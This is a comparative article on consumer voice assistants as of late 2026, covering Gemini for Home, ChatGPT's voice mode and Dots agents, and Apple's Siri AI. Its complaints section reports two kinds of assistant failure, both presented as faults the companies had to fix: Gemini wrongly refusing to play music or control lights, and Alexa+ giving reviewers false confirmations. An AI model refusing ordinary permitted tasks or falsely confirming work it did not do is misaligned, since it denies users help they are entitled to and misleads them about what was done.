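Anyone with a Google speaker can use the basic version of Gemini for Home for free, but long conversations and questions about camera footage cost $10 or $20 a month. Amazon, by contrast, gives Prime members nearly all of Alexa+ and leaves most other Echo owners with the original Alexa.

Google has also moved more slowly. In December 2026, ten months after Amazon opened Alexa+ to the whole United States, Gemini for Home was still officially a preview. For most of that time, many users complained that it did simple tasks worse than Google Assistant, which it is replacing.

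### Replacing Google Assistant

Google announced Gemini for Home on 20 August 2025, six months after Amazon unveiled Alexa+. Kattukaran (2025), in *Gemini for Home*, promised that people would still say "Hey Google" but no longer need Assistant's "rigid commands". On 1 October, Google (2025) followed with a redesigned app, new cameras, a paid plan and a speaker that went on sale nearly nine months later.

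Google began the early access preview in the United States, in English, on 28 October 2025, according to its *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*. People signed up in the Google Home app and waited for an invitation. A month later, many still had no access, and some who had it found Gemini less helpful than Google Assistant, according to Android Central's *This Google Home update improves Gemini's voice assistant and simplifies AI descriptions*.

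Google was about three months into its preview when Alexa+ opened to everyone in the US. Google said "millions of households" had Gemini for Home, and most Americans who asked for it were getting an invitation within 24 hours, according to Particle.news' *Google Accelerates Gemini for Home, Promising 24‑Hour Invites and Third‑Party Speaker Support*. Amazon claimed "tens of millions" of customers. One household can contain several customers, so the gap may have been smaller than it looks, but Amazon was probably well ahead.

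Google expanded Gemini for Home abroad faster than Amazon expanded Alexa+. In its release notes, Google (2026) listed 16 new countries in April and Germany in June, which brought the total to 20. Alexa+ had reached about a dozen countries by the end of October. In May, Google moved Gemini for Home to its Gemini 3.1 model and let nearly all existing users in the countries it then covered opt in.

On 17 June, Chen and Alexander (2026) announced in *Meet the new Google Home Speaker, built for Gemini* that the speaker would go on sale on 25 June for $99.99. It was Google's first new smart speaker in six years, according to eWeek's *Google Gemini Home Speaker Launches June 25 as $99.99 Smart-Home AI Hub* (2026). Google had promised it for spring (*The Gemini-Powered Google Home Speaker Is Finally Here*, 2026), and Kattukaran said the company had used the delay to refine the software, Chrome Unboxed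 reported. The speaker launched in 18 countries, and adding one to a home made the household eligible for Gemini. Amazon's new Echo Dot arrived four months later at the same price.

In July, Google extended Gemini Live, its mode for open-ended conversation, to some first-generation speakers and displays, according to Morgan (2026) in *Your old Google Home device is getting Gemini Live*. Grush (2026) reports in *I replaced Google Assistant with Gemini across my smart home* that the first Home Mini and Nest Hub now have Live, but the original Google Home, the Home Max and the Nest Wifi point do not, because their hardware cannot handle it. Those three can still run the basic assistant. Amazon, by contrast, excludes the first two generations of the Echo from Alexa+.

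Google has taken longer than it planned to replace Assistant, according to mobiFlip's *Google Assistant wird im Sommer 2027 (fast) komplett eingestellt* (2026). It scheduled Assistant's shutdown on Android phones and watches for September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Google reveals final shutdown date for Google Assistant*. Schenck (2026) reported in *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays* that Google will retire Assistant on those devices on 2 August 2027.

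People who upgrade before then cannot switch back, and the upgrade applies to the whole household. Amazon lets people return to the original Alexa and has not said when it will retire it.

### What Gemini for Home can do

Like Alexa+, Gemini for Home accepts several commands in one request. Someone can ask it to lower the blinds, dim the lights, set a 20-minute timer and start a podcast, or to turn off the lights everywhere except one bedroom. People can also correct themselves mid-sentence, according to *Google Unveils New Home Speaker Built For Gemini* (Chowdhry, 2026). For example, a cook could ask for a ten-minute timer and change it to fifteen before finishing the request.

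The assistant can use general knowledge to fill in details missing from a request. It can set an alarm for the start of a football match, find a song from a description of the film scene it played in, or add the ingredients for pad thai, except the peanuts, to a shopping list.

Users can keep talking to Gemini without repeating "Hey Google" in two ways. With Continued Conversation, which Google introduced for Gemini in April, the microphone stays on for a few seconds after each reply. Users have to turn the feature on, whereas Amazon turns on its equivalent when someone joins Alexa+. Gemini Live is for longer discussions. It starts when a user says "let's chat", and the user can then interrupt or change the subject.

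Until recently, Live was awkward to use in a kitchen because people had to end the chat before setting a timer or controlling a light. In mid-November, Google announced a faster version without this limit but said only that it would arrive "soon", according to mobiFlip's *Google kündigt schnelleres Gemini Live für Smart Home an* (2026). The first subscribers received it about a week later.

Google has focused particularly on cameras. Its software writes a description of what each camera records, and people can then ask about the footage. If someone asks "Did the dog go on the couch today?", the assistant answers aloud and can show the clip on a display. Since March, it has also been able to check live video, for example to see whether the bins are out. Household managers can restrict searches of past footage to people whose voices the system recognises.

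Google's Home Brief feature summarises the day's most notable camera events each evening. Users can tell it what to include, such as any birds seen near the house. They can also give the assistant personal details, such as the nanny's name, so that it can work out when she came home.

In May, Google began letting its cameras trigger other devices in the home. A user can describe an event in ordinary words, such as a raccoon near the bin, and choose what should happen when a camera detects it. Wroclawski's Alexa+ routine for his backyard lights responded to any motion at night. Google's version could turn the lights on for a raccoon but not for a cat, if the software can tell them apart.

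### What is free and what costs extra

The core assistant comes with the device at no extra cost, according to Google's *Try the new Gemini for Home voice assistant*. The other functions need Google Home Premium, which has two plans.

| | Free | Premium Standard | Premium Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Price** | Nothing | $10 a month or $100 a year | $20 a month or $200 a year |
| **Home controls, music, timers, lists, calendar and questions** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
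| **Continued Conversation** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Gemini Live** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Creating automations by describing them** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Camera search and Home Brief** | No | No | Yes |

Google set these prices when it introduced the plans in October 2025, and its online store still listed Standard at the same price in September 2026. Standard keeps 30 days of camera event video, and Advanced keeps 60. Google's general AI subscriptions, Google AI Pro and Ultra, also include Premium, so some people who pay for Gemini on their phones already have it.

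The better deal depends mainly on whether a household has Prime. A Prime family with an Echo can talk to Alexa+ as long as it likes at no extra charge, but would pay $100 a year for Gemini Live on a Google speaker. Without Prime, Google's free assistant is far better value, because Amazon has no free version of Alexa+ for Echo devices. Both companies charge extra for some camera functions.

Google charges for long conversations and video analysis, which are probably the functions that cost it most to run. If a very talkative household costs Google about $89 a year, the high estimate for Alexa+, a $100 subscription would just cover that cost.

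However, a fee discourages people from trying the most impressive part of the product. Google has reduced this problem by making Continued Conversation free, which is enough for a recipe and a couple of follow-up questions. It also gave six months of Premium to people who bought the new speaker before 30 September, according to TechRepublic's *Google Launches $99 Gemini-Powered Home Speaker* (2026). If those six months run from the date of purchase, the earliest buyers will have to decide in late December whether to pay, and a year of Standard costs as much as the speaker did.

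### Complaints in the first year

Users' reactions to the change from Assistant were mostly grievances, with an occasional satisfied report, according to Steele (2026), in *Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users*. Google's release notes are useful evidence of what went wrong, because they list what the company had to repair. (Google writes them with Gemini's help and warns that they may need correcting.)

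Many of the faults affected basic tasks. In March, Google fixed snoozing and recurring alarms and changed "turn off the kitchen" so that it affected only lights. In April, it dealt with cases in which Gemini wrongly reported that a list or note did not exist. In May, it fixed mix-ups between a.m. and p.m. in new alarms and restored Apple Music after a fault.

Google also reduced how often Gemini wrongly said it could not play music or control lights. Users can notice these refusals more easily than the false confirmations Alexa+ gave reviewers, but it is hard to see why anyone would prefer a new assistant that refuses jobs the old one did.

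Both companies also had to make their assistants less talkative. Google shortened Gemini's alarm confirmation from "Alright, I've created an alarm for 9 AM" to "Alarm set for 9 AM".

Complaints continued through the summer. In August, Google improved Gemini for Home's Spotify, lighting and broadcast controls, but users were still unhappy (Morgan, 2026, *Google upgrades Gemini for Home with better Spotify, lighting and broadcast controls*). Users criticised the company for "missing and broken features", according to TechRadar's *‘I just hope this all gets fixed soon’*.

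In November, *Poll* (Walker, 2026) collected readers' reactions to the date for Assistant's retirement. One reader had set up automations to replace voice commands that no longer worked. Another wrote that Gemini could not run a good-morning routine and sometimes took a minute or more to set a reminder. People who comment on news of a forced change are likely to be the angriest customers, so these remarks do not show how common the problems were. But they are easier to believe because they concern the same everyday tasks that Google had been fixing all year.

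### Did the autumn updates help?

Google released fixes throughout the autumn. At the end of September, it improved the command for finding a lost phone (Schoon, 2026, *Google Home update rolling out with better 'Find My Phone' voice commands*). A major patch followed a month later, after Gemini had been "struggling", according to Diaz (2026, *Gemini acting funny?*). The first November update improved complex commands and sped up timers, alarms and Broadcasts, the spoken announcements that people send to their speakers (Keverenge, 2026, *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands*).

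*Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that faster responses to common smart-home commands had reached all early access users by 25 November. Google also fixed a fault that could make Gemini lose track of which lights someone had just turned off, and another that had made it reply that nothing was playing when someone asked it to stop the music.

Google published some figures for earlier speed improvements. In March, it said that everyday commands such as "turn on the lights" would be up to 40% faster. In late April, it promised to save up to another 1.5 seconds on commands for lights and plugs for people who spoke English, French or Spanish. Both figures are best cases, and Google did not say how long a command took before or after. But a command can become 1.5 seconds faster only if it took longer than that, so some people must still have been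 waiting more than 1.5 seconds for a light or plug in April, after the March improvement.

The evidence for November comes from user reports. Steele described a Nest Mini owner on Reddit who had put off the upgrade and planned to go back to Assistant by setting up a new home in the app, but was impressed by how quickly Gemini turned lights on and off. Another user, who had used Gemini since 2025, wrote that the latest update had taken their devices from "unusable to usable". Brady Snyder of Android Authority also found that timers and lights had suddenly become "snappy".

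In a poll Walker published, 48% of voters said Gemini for Home had improved, 27% said it was as bad as ever, 5% had always been happy with it, and 20% had not yet switched. Among those who had switched, 60% had noticed an improvement. The poll had only 64 voters, all self-selected, so it supports the other reports but adds little to them.

On 3 December, Grush gave the most detailed account of upgrading a whole home. Most of his devices kept working after the upgrade, apart from one cheap smart plug, and even his older Google speakers had "improved dramatically" with the latest updates. His JBL and Lenovo displays had not received Gemini. The JBL could still control the home through Assistant, but it failed to understand questions more often than before.

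Grush therefore advised people with Google's own speakers to upgrade and owners of other brands to be more careful. He told Sonos owners to wait for official support, because switching the household to Gemini can break Sonos's special commands. Google says every third-party speaker should eventually get the core features.

The improvement on Google's own devices is probably real, since people who had disliked the assistant noticed it at about the same time. But these reports cover only a few weeks, and most concern speed, which does not help users whose routines still fail to run.

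### Google's advantages

Google makes Android, so it can offer the same assistant on a person's phone and home devices. Amazon has to persuade phone users to install an app. Google can also use its search engine for answers and Google Calendar, which many families already use, for appointments. Google develops its own models and supplies model technology for Apple's new Siri, while Amazon relies partly on Anthropic's models.

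Google can also reach homes through other manufacturers. In May 2026, it offered hardware companies tested designs for devices with Gemini for Home, including the chips and microphones, according to Google's *Empowering service providers and hardware partners with Gemini for Home* (2026).

Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced on 28 October 2026 that the Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, PPC Land reported. These people use Gemini mainly on phones and computers. The "millions of households" that Google reported around February are a better guide to its position in the home, though that figure is vague and now old. Google notes in the small print of an information sheet on Premium that the home features "work independently of Gemini apps".

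Someone who uses the Gemini app at work every day may still want a speaker with the same assistant. But the familiar name could also raise expectations that Gemini for Home does not meet, especially if the buyer then discovers that open-ended conversation costs another $10 a month.

### Old speakers and discontinued products

Between 2020 and 2026, Google gave people little new reason to choose its speakers over an Echo. As a result, many of the devices it now has to support are old, and Amazon had more chances to sell to households replacing a speaker. Google supports even the original Google Home, which helps existing owners but requires a demanding new assistant to work on hardware from 2016.

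Customers also have reason to wonder how long Google will support what they buy. The company will close its Nest app on 25 January 2027, a little over six months before it retires Assistant, and move users to Google Home. It had already removed features from Assistant in 2024 and 2025. Google said it made the first removals to focus on quality and reliability, while the later ones were meant to move devices to Gemini. According to Steele, some users suspect that Google deliberately made Assistant worse so that they would switch, though this suspicion is based on their own impressions.

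In a later poll that Grush published, 28% of voters planned to leave Google's smart-home products and 21% planned to switch to Gemini, a difference of only two people among 29 votes. Even so, the August deadline gives Amazon an opportunity, because every household still using Assistant will have to get used to a new one anyway. Families with Prime may try Alexa+ instead, particularly if Gemini does not yet support their current speaker.

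## How does ChatGPT compete without a speaker in the home?

OpenAI does not yet sell a speaker. People talk to ChatGPT mainly through its phone app, and they have to open it and tap a button before speaking. That makes ChatGPT a poor substitute for an Echo for turning on a light. These extra steps matter much less in long conversations, which OpenAI has twice rebuilt its voice software to improve.

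The company now also offers personal agents called Dots, which can shop and send email, to people who pay $20 a month. It is developing a speaker, but has told a court that its first device will not ship before the end of February 2027.

### How the voice mode works

ChatGPT's original voice mode used three models in sequence, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). One transcribed speech, a language model wrote an answer, and another model read it aloud. This let people talk to OpenAI's best text models, but the language model received only a transcript, without the speaker's tone. Replies were also slow because each model started only after the previous one finished.

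In summer 2024, OpenAI introduced Advanced Voice Mode, which used a single speech-to-speech model and replied faster. It felt at first like a major upgrade over Siri and Alexa, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to*. But the model still waited for silence before answering, so it could cut people off when they paused to think, and background noise could confuse it.

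Handling sound directly also meant weaker reasoning, because the model that spoke was no longer OpenAI's best one. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Voice Mode Now Works Inside Your Existing Conversation* (2025) reported that OpenAI moved voice into the ordinary chat window in November 2025, letting users see text, images and maps as they talked. Typed questions then went to GPT-5.1, but spoken ones still went to the older, less capable GPT-4o. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s voice mode just got a major upgrade* warned that people would not get quite the same answers by voice. GPT-4o was still the default voice model in April 2026, Thurrott reported, two months after Amazon opened Alexa+ to everyone in the US.

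OpenAI replaced it on 8 July with GPT-Live, which is "full duplex", meaning it processes incoming sound while speaking. The model determines many times a second whether to talk, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool. Users can therefore interrupt an answer, or stop to think without losing their turn. GPT-Live also says "mhmm" to show that it is following, though users can ask it to stay quiet.

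To improve the answers, OpenAI designed GPT-Live to pass questions that need a web search or careful reasoning to a text model and keep talking until the result comes back. OpenAI can then improve the reasoning without rebuilding the voice. The text model was GPT-5.5 at launch, and OpenAI added GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra as options on 9 September. OpenAI released the current voice models, GPT-Live-1.1 and a smaller version called Quip, on 15 October with more natural accents, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*.

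Alexa+ also uses different models for easy and hard requests. Talking during the wait is a good way to hide latency, but only when people want to talk. Someone turning off the bedroom light doesn't want to hear "let me see" first. The voice model also has to identify which questions are hard. If it answers one it should have passed on, the user gets a weaker answer in the same confident voice.

In OpenAI's own tests, people strongly preferred GPT-Live to Advanced Voice Mode after conversations of five to ten minutes. GPT-Live also did better on expert science questions, difficult web searches and simulated calls to a phone company's support line. Much of the improvement in science and search probably came from the text model behind it. These tests are good evidence that GPT-Live is better than the mode it replaced, but they don't show how reliably it carries out short commands or whether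 it is better than Alexa+.

### How long can people talk, and for how much?

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice* measures use over a rolling 24 hours. The table combines its limits for the cheaper plans with those OpenAI set for Pro in September.

| Plan | Voice conversation in 24 hours | Voice model |
|---|---|---|
| **Free** | Limited, with no published figure | Smaller |
| **Go** | 3 hours | Smaller |
| **Plus, $20 a month** | 3 hours | Larger |
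| **Pro, $100 a month** | 15 hours | Larger |
| **Pro, $200 a month** | Unlimited | Larger |

Three hours a day is plenty for most people. The free plan is harder to judge because it allowed two hours a day in April, but OpenAI now says only that the limit may change. In August, OpenAI made text chats unlimited for free users but kept separate limits on other uses, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026). Amazon's free chat offers only text.

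ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month, almost exactly what Amazon charges for Alexa+ without Prime. But OpenAI has no delivery service or video library to bundle with ChatGPT, so it has to persuade people that the assistant itself is worth the price.

### What can ChatGPT do in a house?

ChatGPT's voice mode works on phones, on computers and in cars, and it can now do more than answer questions. When GPT-Live launched, it could not use connected apps or plugins, the add-ons that link ChatGPT to other services, according to Thurrott (2026). OpenAI added support for them on 23 September and, a month later, released plugins for Apple's iCloud Mail and Calendar on every plan. A user can ask aloud whether Thursday evening is free and have ChatGPT put a dinner in the calendar.

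Subscribers with access to Work, ChatGPT's mode for longer tasks, can also ask ChatGPT by voice to create a document or spreadsheet or to use a web browser. If they end the call before the task is finished, it can continue in text.

ChatGPT can write a tool call to control a household device as well as Alexa+ can, but it needs a plugin or some other connection to reach the device. OpenAI's release notes for October 2026 list no features for household devices. OpenAI would have to build the connections that Amazon already has, or persuade device makers to build them, before ChatGPT could replace an Echo.

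In cars, ChatGPT is limited by running as an app on another company's system. It has worked in CarPlay, Apple's software for car screens, since spring 2026. It has no wake word there, so drivers have to open the app (MacRumors, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT in CarPlay*, it also cannot control the car or other apps, or see maps or the car's live location. Drivers can therefore discuss general topics with it but cannot ask how far it is to the next petrol station.

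Apple has also offered ChatGPT inside Siri since late 2024. It has since chosen Google's Gemini as its main AI partner, but Siri still offered ChatGPT in July 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

### Short commands and long conversations

Having to use a phone is a bigger drawback for short requests than for long conversations. Suppose it takes ten seconds to find a phone, unlock it, open ChatGPT and start a voice conversation. That is five times as long as the roughly two seconds it takes to ask for a lamp to be turned on, and walking to the switch would be quicker. The same ten seconds add less than 1% to a 20-minute conversation about a child's science project.

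An always-listening speaker has other advantages in a kitchen. A cook with dough on both hands can set a timer from across the room. A young child without a phone can use the speaker, as can a visiting grandparent who has never installed an app.

ChatGPT offers little competition for music, timers and lights, but it competes much more directly for the open questions that Alexa+ can now answer. Asking an Echo these questions saves only a few seconds over using a phone, and many people are already used to asking ChatGPT. People could therefore keep their Echos and still take their longer questions to their phones.

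Users can work around ChatGPT's lack of a wake word by leaving a voice conversation open in the kitchen. GPT-Live suits this better than its predecessor because it can keep quiet when asked and is less easily distracted by other people talking. But if OpenAI counts silence toward a Plus subscriber's three-hour allowance, an evening of cooking could use up most of it. An Echo can wait for its wake word all day without using up an allowance.

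### How many people talk to ChatGPT?

OpenAI said at its developer conference on 29 September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. That figure includes everyone who types a question or uploads a photo, so it is a poor measure of voice use.

The best figure for how many people speak to ChatGPT comes from July, when OpenAI reported that more than 150 million people a week talked to it "using features like Voice and Dictation". That is roughly one in eight users, if the total was about the same then as in September. But Dictation only turns speech into a written message, and OpenAI did not say how many of the 150 million held a spoken conversation.

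Amazon has not published a weekly count for Alexa+, so nobody can say whether more people speak to it or to ChatGPT. eMarketer's forecast of about 77 million Alexa users covers only the United States and includes users of the original version, whereas OpenAI's figure of 150 million is worldwide.

OpenAI expects speech to become the main way people use AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026). That is still a long way off, since apparently only one in eight of its users speaks to ChatGPT in a given week.

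### One person's assistant or the whole household's

Each ChatGPT account has its own conversations, memory, settings and subscription. At the end of October, OpenAI began letting people stay signed in to two accounts in the phone app, which is convenient for someone with a work account and a private one. The two accounts still don't share chats or memory, so the feature doesn't give a family a shared assistant.

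An Echo in the kitchen answers whoever speaks to it, and one Prime membership covers the household. Four ChatGPT Plus subscriptions would cost $960 a year, compared with $139 for Prime. Few families would buy four when ChatGPT has a free version, but free users get less time and the smaller voice model.

The two designs also suit different jobs. If one parent tells the kitchen speaker that the dog has eaten, the other can ask the speaker an hour later whether the dog has been fed. ChatGPT on the second parent's phone would not have that information unless somebody had put it in a calendar or message that ChatGPT could read. A personal account is better for planning a surprise party, or for a conversation about work that continues on the train.

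OpenAI lets parents link their ChatGPT accounts to a teenager's and decide whether the teenager may use Voice. This gives parents some control over the teenager's assistant, but it doesn't give the family a shared one.

### Dots

OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September 2026. A user gives a Dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and sets what it may do without asking. The Dot then works on its own computer in OpenAI's cloud, including between conversations, and brings back results for the user to review. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases. In October, OpenAI began testing text messaging between some US subscribers and their Dots.

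Amazon wants Alexa+ to do many of the same errands. LifeVal, OpenAI's test for agents of this kind, includes finding and booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists. A parent could ask Alexa+ to order dinner through Grubhub, or have a Dot look for a swimming class over several days. The Dot does not need a speaker because it does most of its work when nobody is talking to it.

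Dots are also personal. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) reported that Dots and Meta's rival agent can access a user's email, logins and calendar. That access helps with one adult's errands but would be awkward on a device that answers anyone in the room. At launch, OpenAI limited Dots to users aged 18 and over.

At first, the cheapest personal plan with Dots cost $100 a month. On 2 December, OpenAI opened them to Plus subscribers at $20 and released them in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. A month earlier, Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, had called them "compute-heavy" and said they would need a breakthrough in efficiency to reach a mass audience. OpenAI now says it has made that breakthrough. It has begun sending some tasks to cheaper models, and it says GPT-6.2 Sol costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on more demanding everyday tasks.

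The new price is a fifth of the old one. If Plus subscribers use Dots as much as Pro subscribers did, and Sol replaces Astra for all their tasks, OpenAI's costs per person would fall slightly more than its price. Neither condition is certain, because Dots still use Astra for some work and it is hard to predict how much people will ask of an agent that runs continuously.

OpenAI has less room for error than Amazon, which can support Alexa+ with profits from its other businesses. OpenAI expects to burn through $45 billion in cash this year and is struggling to raise $20 billion from investors, according to reports that Forlini cites.

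Amazon also has some power over what Dots can do. If it goes ahead with its plan to block OpenAI's shopping agents, a Dot will not be able to order from Amazon, which is probably the shop a Prime family uses most. But Amazon also earns money from OpenAI's growth, because OpenAI agreed in November 2025 to buy $38 billion of computing from AWS over seven years.

### OpenAI's own speaker

In 2025, OpenAI paid $6.5 billion for io, the hardware start-up of Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief. OpenAI originally aimed to ship a device by the end of 2026. In February 2026, it told a court that its first device would not reach customers before the end of February 2027 and that it had not yet created packaging or marketing materials, according to MacRumors (2026). The filing came in a trademark case brought by iyO, an audio company, and OpenAI also agreed not to use the name "io" for its products.

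That is the most recent date OpenAI has confirmed, and it is only the earliest possible one. The company had earlier said it would unveil the device in the second half of 2026, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Drops ‘io’ Branding for Planned AI Hardware*. In July, *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot* (Horne, 2026) still reported a plan to show it in 2026 and release it in 2027.

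The other details come from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI wants its speaker to feel alive*, they described a screenless speaker that would control household appliances, play media, respond to messages and answer questions with ChatGPT. Parts of it would move by themselves to make it seem alive. Horne added that owners could carry it around the house and that it might have cameras and other sensors.

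OpenAI's speaker would cost between $300 and $400, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Redefine Smart Speakers With First AI Device* (2026). That is three or four times the price of Amazon's new Echo Dot, so the speaker would have to be much better at something people care about, and it would still need to connect to their lights and locks.

A legal fight with Apple could further delay OpenAI's speaker. Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees in July, alleging that they had taken trade secrets for the hardware project. In August it asked for an order to stop them using or spreading its confidential information, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI denied any interest in other companies' secrets and filed counterclaims on 27 November, according to MacDailyNews' *OpenAI countersues Apple, alleging trade secret theft and supplier pressure* (2026). Gizchina's *OpenAI Countersues Apple Over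 Trade Secrets* (2026) reported that OpenAI accused Apple of stealing OpenAI's secrets and pressing suppliers that both companies use, and that Apple called this a distraction. If a court found Apple's designs in the speaker, OpenAI might have to change it before release.

A speaker could save people from reaching for a phone, but it would also put a personal assistant in a shared room. Bloomberg's sources said the speaker would learn from information such as its owner's emails. If a teenager or a dinner guest asks it what is happening on Saturday, OpenAI will need a way to decide how much information from those emails to include in the answer.

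## Why was Apple's new Siri late, and what did it deliver?

Apple promised a more capable Siri in June 2024 and released it on 14 September 2026, seven months after Amazon opened Alexa+ to everyone in the United States. Like Amazon, Apple struggled to combine new AI software with an assistant people already used. It eventually rebuilt Siri on models developed with Google, its main competitor in phone software.

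Reviewers have found the new version, Siri AI, very good at finding things in a user's messages, emails and photos. Some found it slower or less dependable than the old Siri at small jobs such as pausing a podcast. It reached Apple's home devices only in November, still labelled a beta.

### The promise and the postponement

Apple announced the new Siri at its annual developer conference in June 2024. The assistant was supposed to understand personal context, such as a user's messages and appointments, and to carry out actions inside apps. Apple advertised these abilities before they were ready. AppleInsider's *Siri may only get minor Apple Intelligence improvements before iOS 19* describes an example from the ads in which a user could ask for the name of someone they had met, and Siri would look in their calendar for the answer.

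On 7 March 2025, Apple announced that the new Siri features needed more time and that it expected to release them in the coming year (TidBITS, 2025). One TidBITS reader called the old Siri "a great cooking timer", though it sometimes gave a timer the wrong name, and found it much better in the car than at home.

The best-reported reason for the delay is that in early 2025 Siri was still an "unfinished hybrid of its old and new systems", as AppleInsider put it, citing Bloomberg. The old system searched the web and set timers, and a separate AI system was meant to handle the new kinds of request.

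A hybrid like this has trouble with requests that need both systems. For example, "Set a timer for when Dad's train gets in" requires the new system to find the train in a message and the old one to set the timer. Former Amazon employees described much the same difficulty with Alexa. Apple later said it had rebuilt Siri "from the ground up", which suggests it gave up on joining the two systems.

The postponement also hurt Apple's position against Amazon, which had unveiled Alexa+ nine days earlier. A CNBC article quoted by the Wisconsin School of Business named Amazon among the rivals Apple risked falling behind.

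### New managers and a settlement

In the same month, Bloomberg reported that Mike Rockwell, who had led development of the Vision Pro headset, was taking over Siri from John Giannandrea, Apple's head of AI. In December 2025, Apple announced that Giannandrea would retire and that Amar Subramanya would become vice-president of AI. Rockwell and Subramanya appeared with Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, when he explained the new Siri to reporters in June 2026.

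John Ternus, previously head of hardware engineering, replaced Tim Cook as Apple's chief executive on 1 September 2026. This was two weeks before the release, too late for him to influence the software much in that role.

Meanwhile, customers had sued Apple over the features it had advertised but not delivered. In May 2026, Apple sought approval for a $250 million class-action settlement covering about 36 million phones, according to TechCabal's *From Siri AI to iOS27* (2026). The phones were iPhone 16 models and the iPhone 15 Pro and Pro Max, sold between June 2024 and March 2025. If every owner claimed, the settlement would pay about $7 a phone before legal costs, but many people usually don't claim, so those who do could get more.

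### The agreement with Google

On 12 January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement under which Apple would base its next generation of models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. According to the joint statement published by Google (2026), the new models would power a more personalised Siri "coming this year", and Apple had concluded that Google's technology offered "the most capable foundation" for them. This was a notable concession for Apple, which prefers to make the important parts of its products itself.

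When Amazon opened Alexa+ to all US customers three weeks later, iPhone owners still had the old Siri. Apple had promised a new one by the end of the year.

Apple's home products were also delayed. In March, Gadget Hacks' *New HomePod and HomePod mini Release Delay* passed on a report by Bloomberg's Mark Gurman that a new HomePod mini speaker and Apple TV box had been ready since the previous year, but that Apple was holding them back because the new Siri was not stable enough. AppleInsider, also citing Gurman, reported that employees were already using both devices at Apple's headquarters. This evidence is second-hand, but it is consistent with Apple's announcement of both products in October.

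The new Siri's September release met Apple's January promise, which gave no month, but it came much later than Apple had previously promised.

### What does Siri take from Gemini?

After Apple unveiled Siri AI on 8 June 2026, Craig Federighi said that Apple used none of the models Google offers its customers, nor the systems Google uses to deliver them, according to 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI*. Siri AI does not rely on Google Search either. For current events, it uses a service Apple has developed over many years.

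So Siri AI does not send questions to the Gemini app. But Google contributed more than Federighi's list of things Apple does not use might suggest. Subramanya described five models. Apple designed four of them for its own chips, trained them on proprietary data and then refined them with the help of Google's most advanced Gemini models. The published transcript is garbled at this point, but he probably said that Apple used Gemini's "outputs". That would be a form of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

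The fifth and most capable model, AFM Cloud Pro, runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. Apple extended its own server system, Private Cloud Compute, to those machines, so it uses Google's data centres without using the service Google sells to other Gemini customers. (AFM stands for Apple Foundation Models.)

| Model | Where it runs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **AFM Core** | On the device | Apple's standard on-device model |
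| **AFM Core Advanced** | On newer devices with more memory | More expressive voices, better dictation |
| **AFM Cloud** | Servers with Apple chips | Server requests, at low cost and with short delays |
| **AFM Cloud Image** | Servers with Apple chips | Making and editing pictures |
| **AFM Cloud Pro** | Nvidia chips in Google's cloud | Complex reasoning and tasks that need several tools |

This arrangement gave Apple a strong model that it did not have to develop alone, but made it dependent on a competitor. The Next Web pointed out in July that Apple was about to enter the smart home market with technology licensed from a direct rival in that market. Amazon's dependence on Anthropic is a milder case, because Anthropic does not sell a home speaker.

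### On the phone or on a server?

An iPhone with Siri AI does more processing on the device than an Echo, which sends nearly everything people say after the wake word to Amazon's servers. Models on the phone convert speech to text, produce Siri's voice and interpret what is on the screen, and they can handle some requests entirely.

Software called the System Orchestrator coordinates each request. It can search an index of the user's messages, photos and other content, read what is on the screen, and find the actions that apps offer. The index and the list of actions stay on the phone. If a request needs a more capable model, the orchestrator uses one on a server, and Apple says the server does not store the request.

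David Pogue, who also tested Alexa+, asked Siri AI for the name of the barbecue restaurant he had visited on his last trip to Austin. It answered "Terry Black's BBQ", based on his photos. According to Federighi, the phone itself searched his photo library. A model then had to connect the photo, the city and the restaurant, and it could have run on the phone or on a server. Apple's software makes that choice for the user, trying to match each request to the model that will answer best with the shortest delay.

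Amazon's engineers have the same aim when they route requests among their models. Apple has an advantage because customers have already paid for the phone's chip, so requests handled there cost Apple almost nothing. Server requests cost Apple money, and it limits use of some features that depend on its larger models. Most plans for iCloud+, its paid storage service, raise those limits, according to 9to5Mac.

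### What Apple released

Siri AI arrived with iOS 27, the 2026 iPhone software, and the matching updates for Apple's other devices. It was free but officially a beta, and at first it worked only in English. Apple planned to add French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish in October, according to Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish*. It announced more languages on October 26.

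Many people who installed iOS 27 did not get the new assistant. Thurrott's *Apple Reveals New Siri AI and Other Software Updates* (2026) reported that the update runs on phones as old as the 2019 iPhone 11, but that Siri AI needs an iPhone 15 Pro, 15 Pro Max, or an iPhone 16 or later. The more expressive voices and improved dictation need an even newer phone, such as an iPhone Air or 17 Pro. Amazon's choice to run its models on servers looks better here, since even an Echo several years old can use Alexa+.

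In its June announcement, Apple (2026) described three main abilities:

- **Personal context.** Siri AI can find a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message, or a hotel confirmation number in an old email. It can also search other companies' apps if their developers connect them to Apple's index.
- **Awareness of the screen.** If a text message mentions a potluck dinner, the user can discuss what to bring and add a recipe to the Notes app.
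- **Actions across apps.** It can draft an email, or edit a set of photos and send them to someone.

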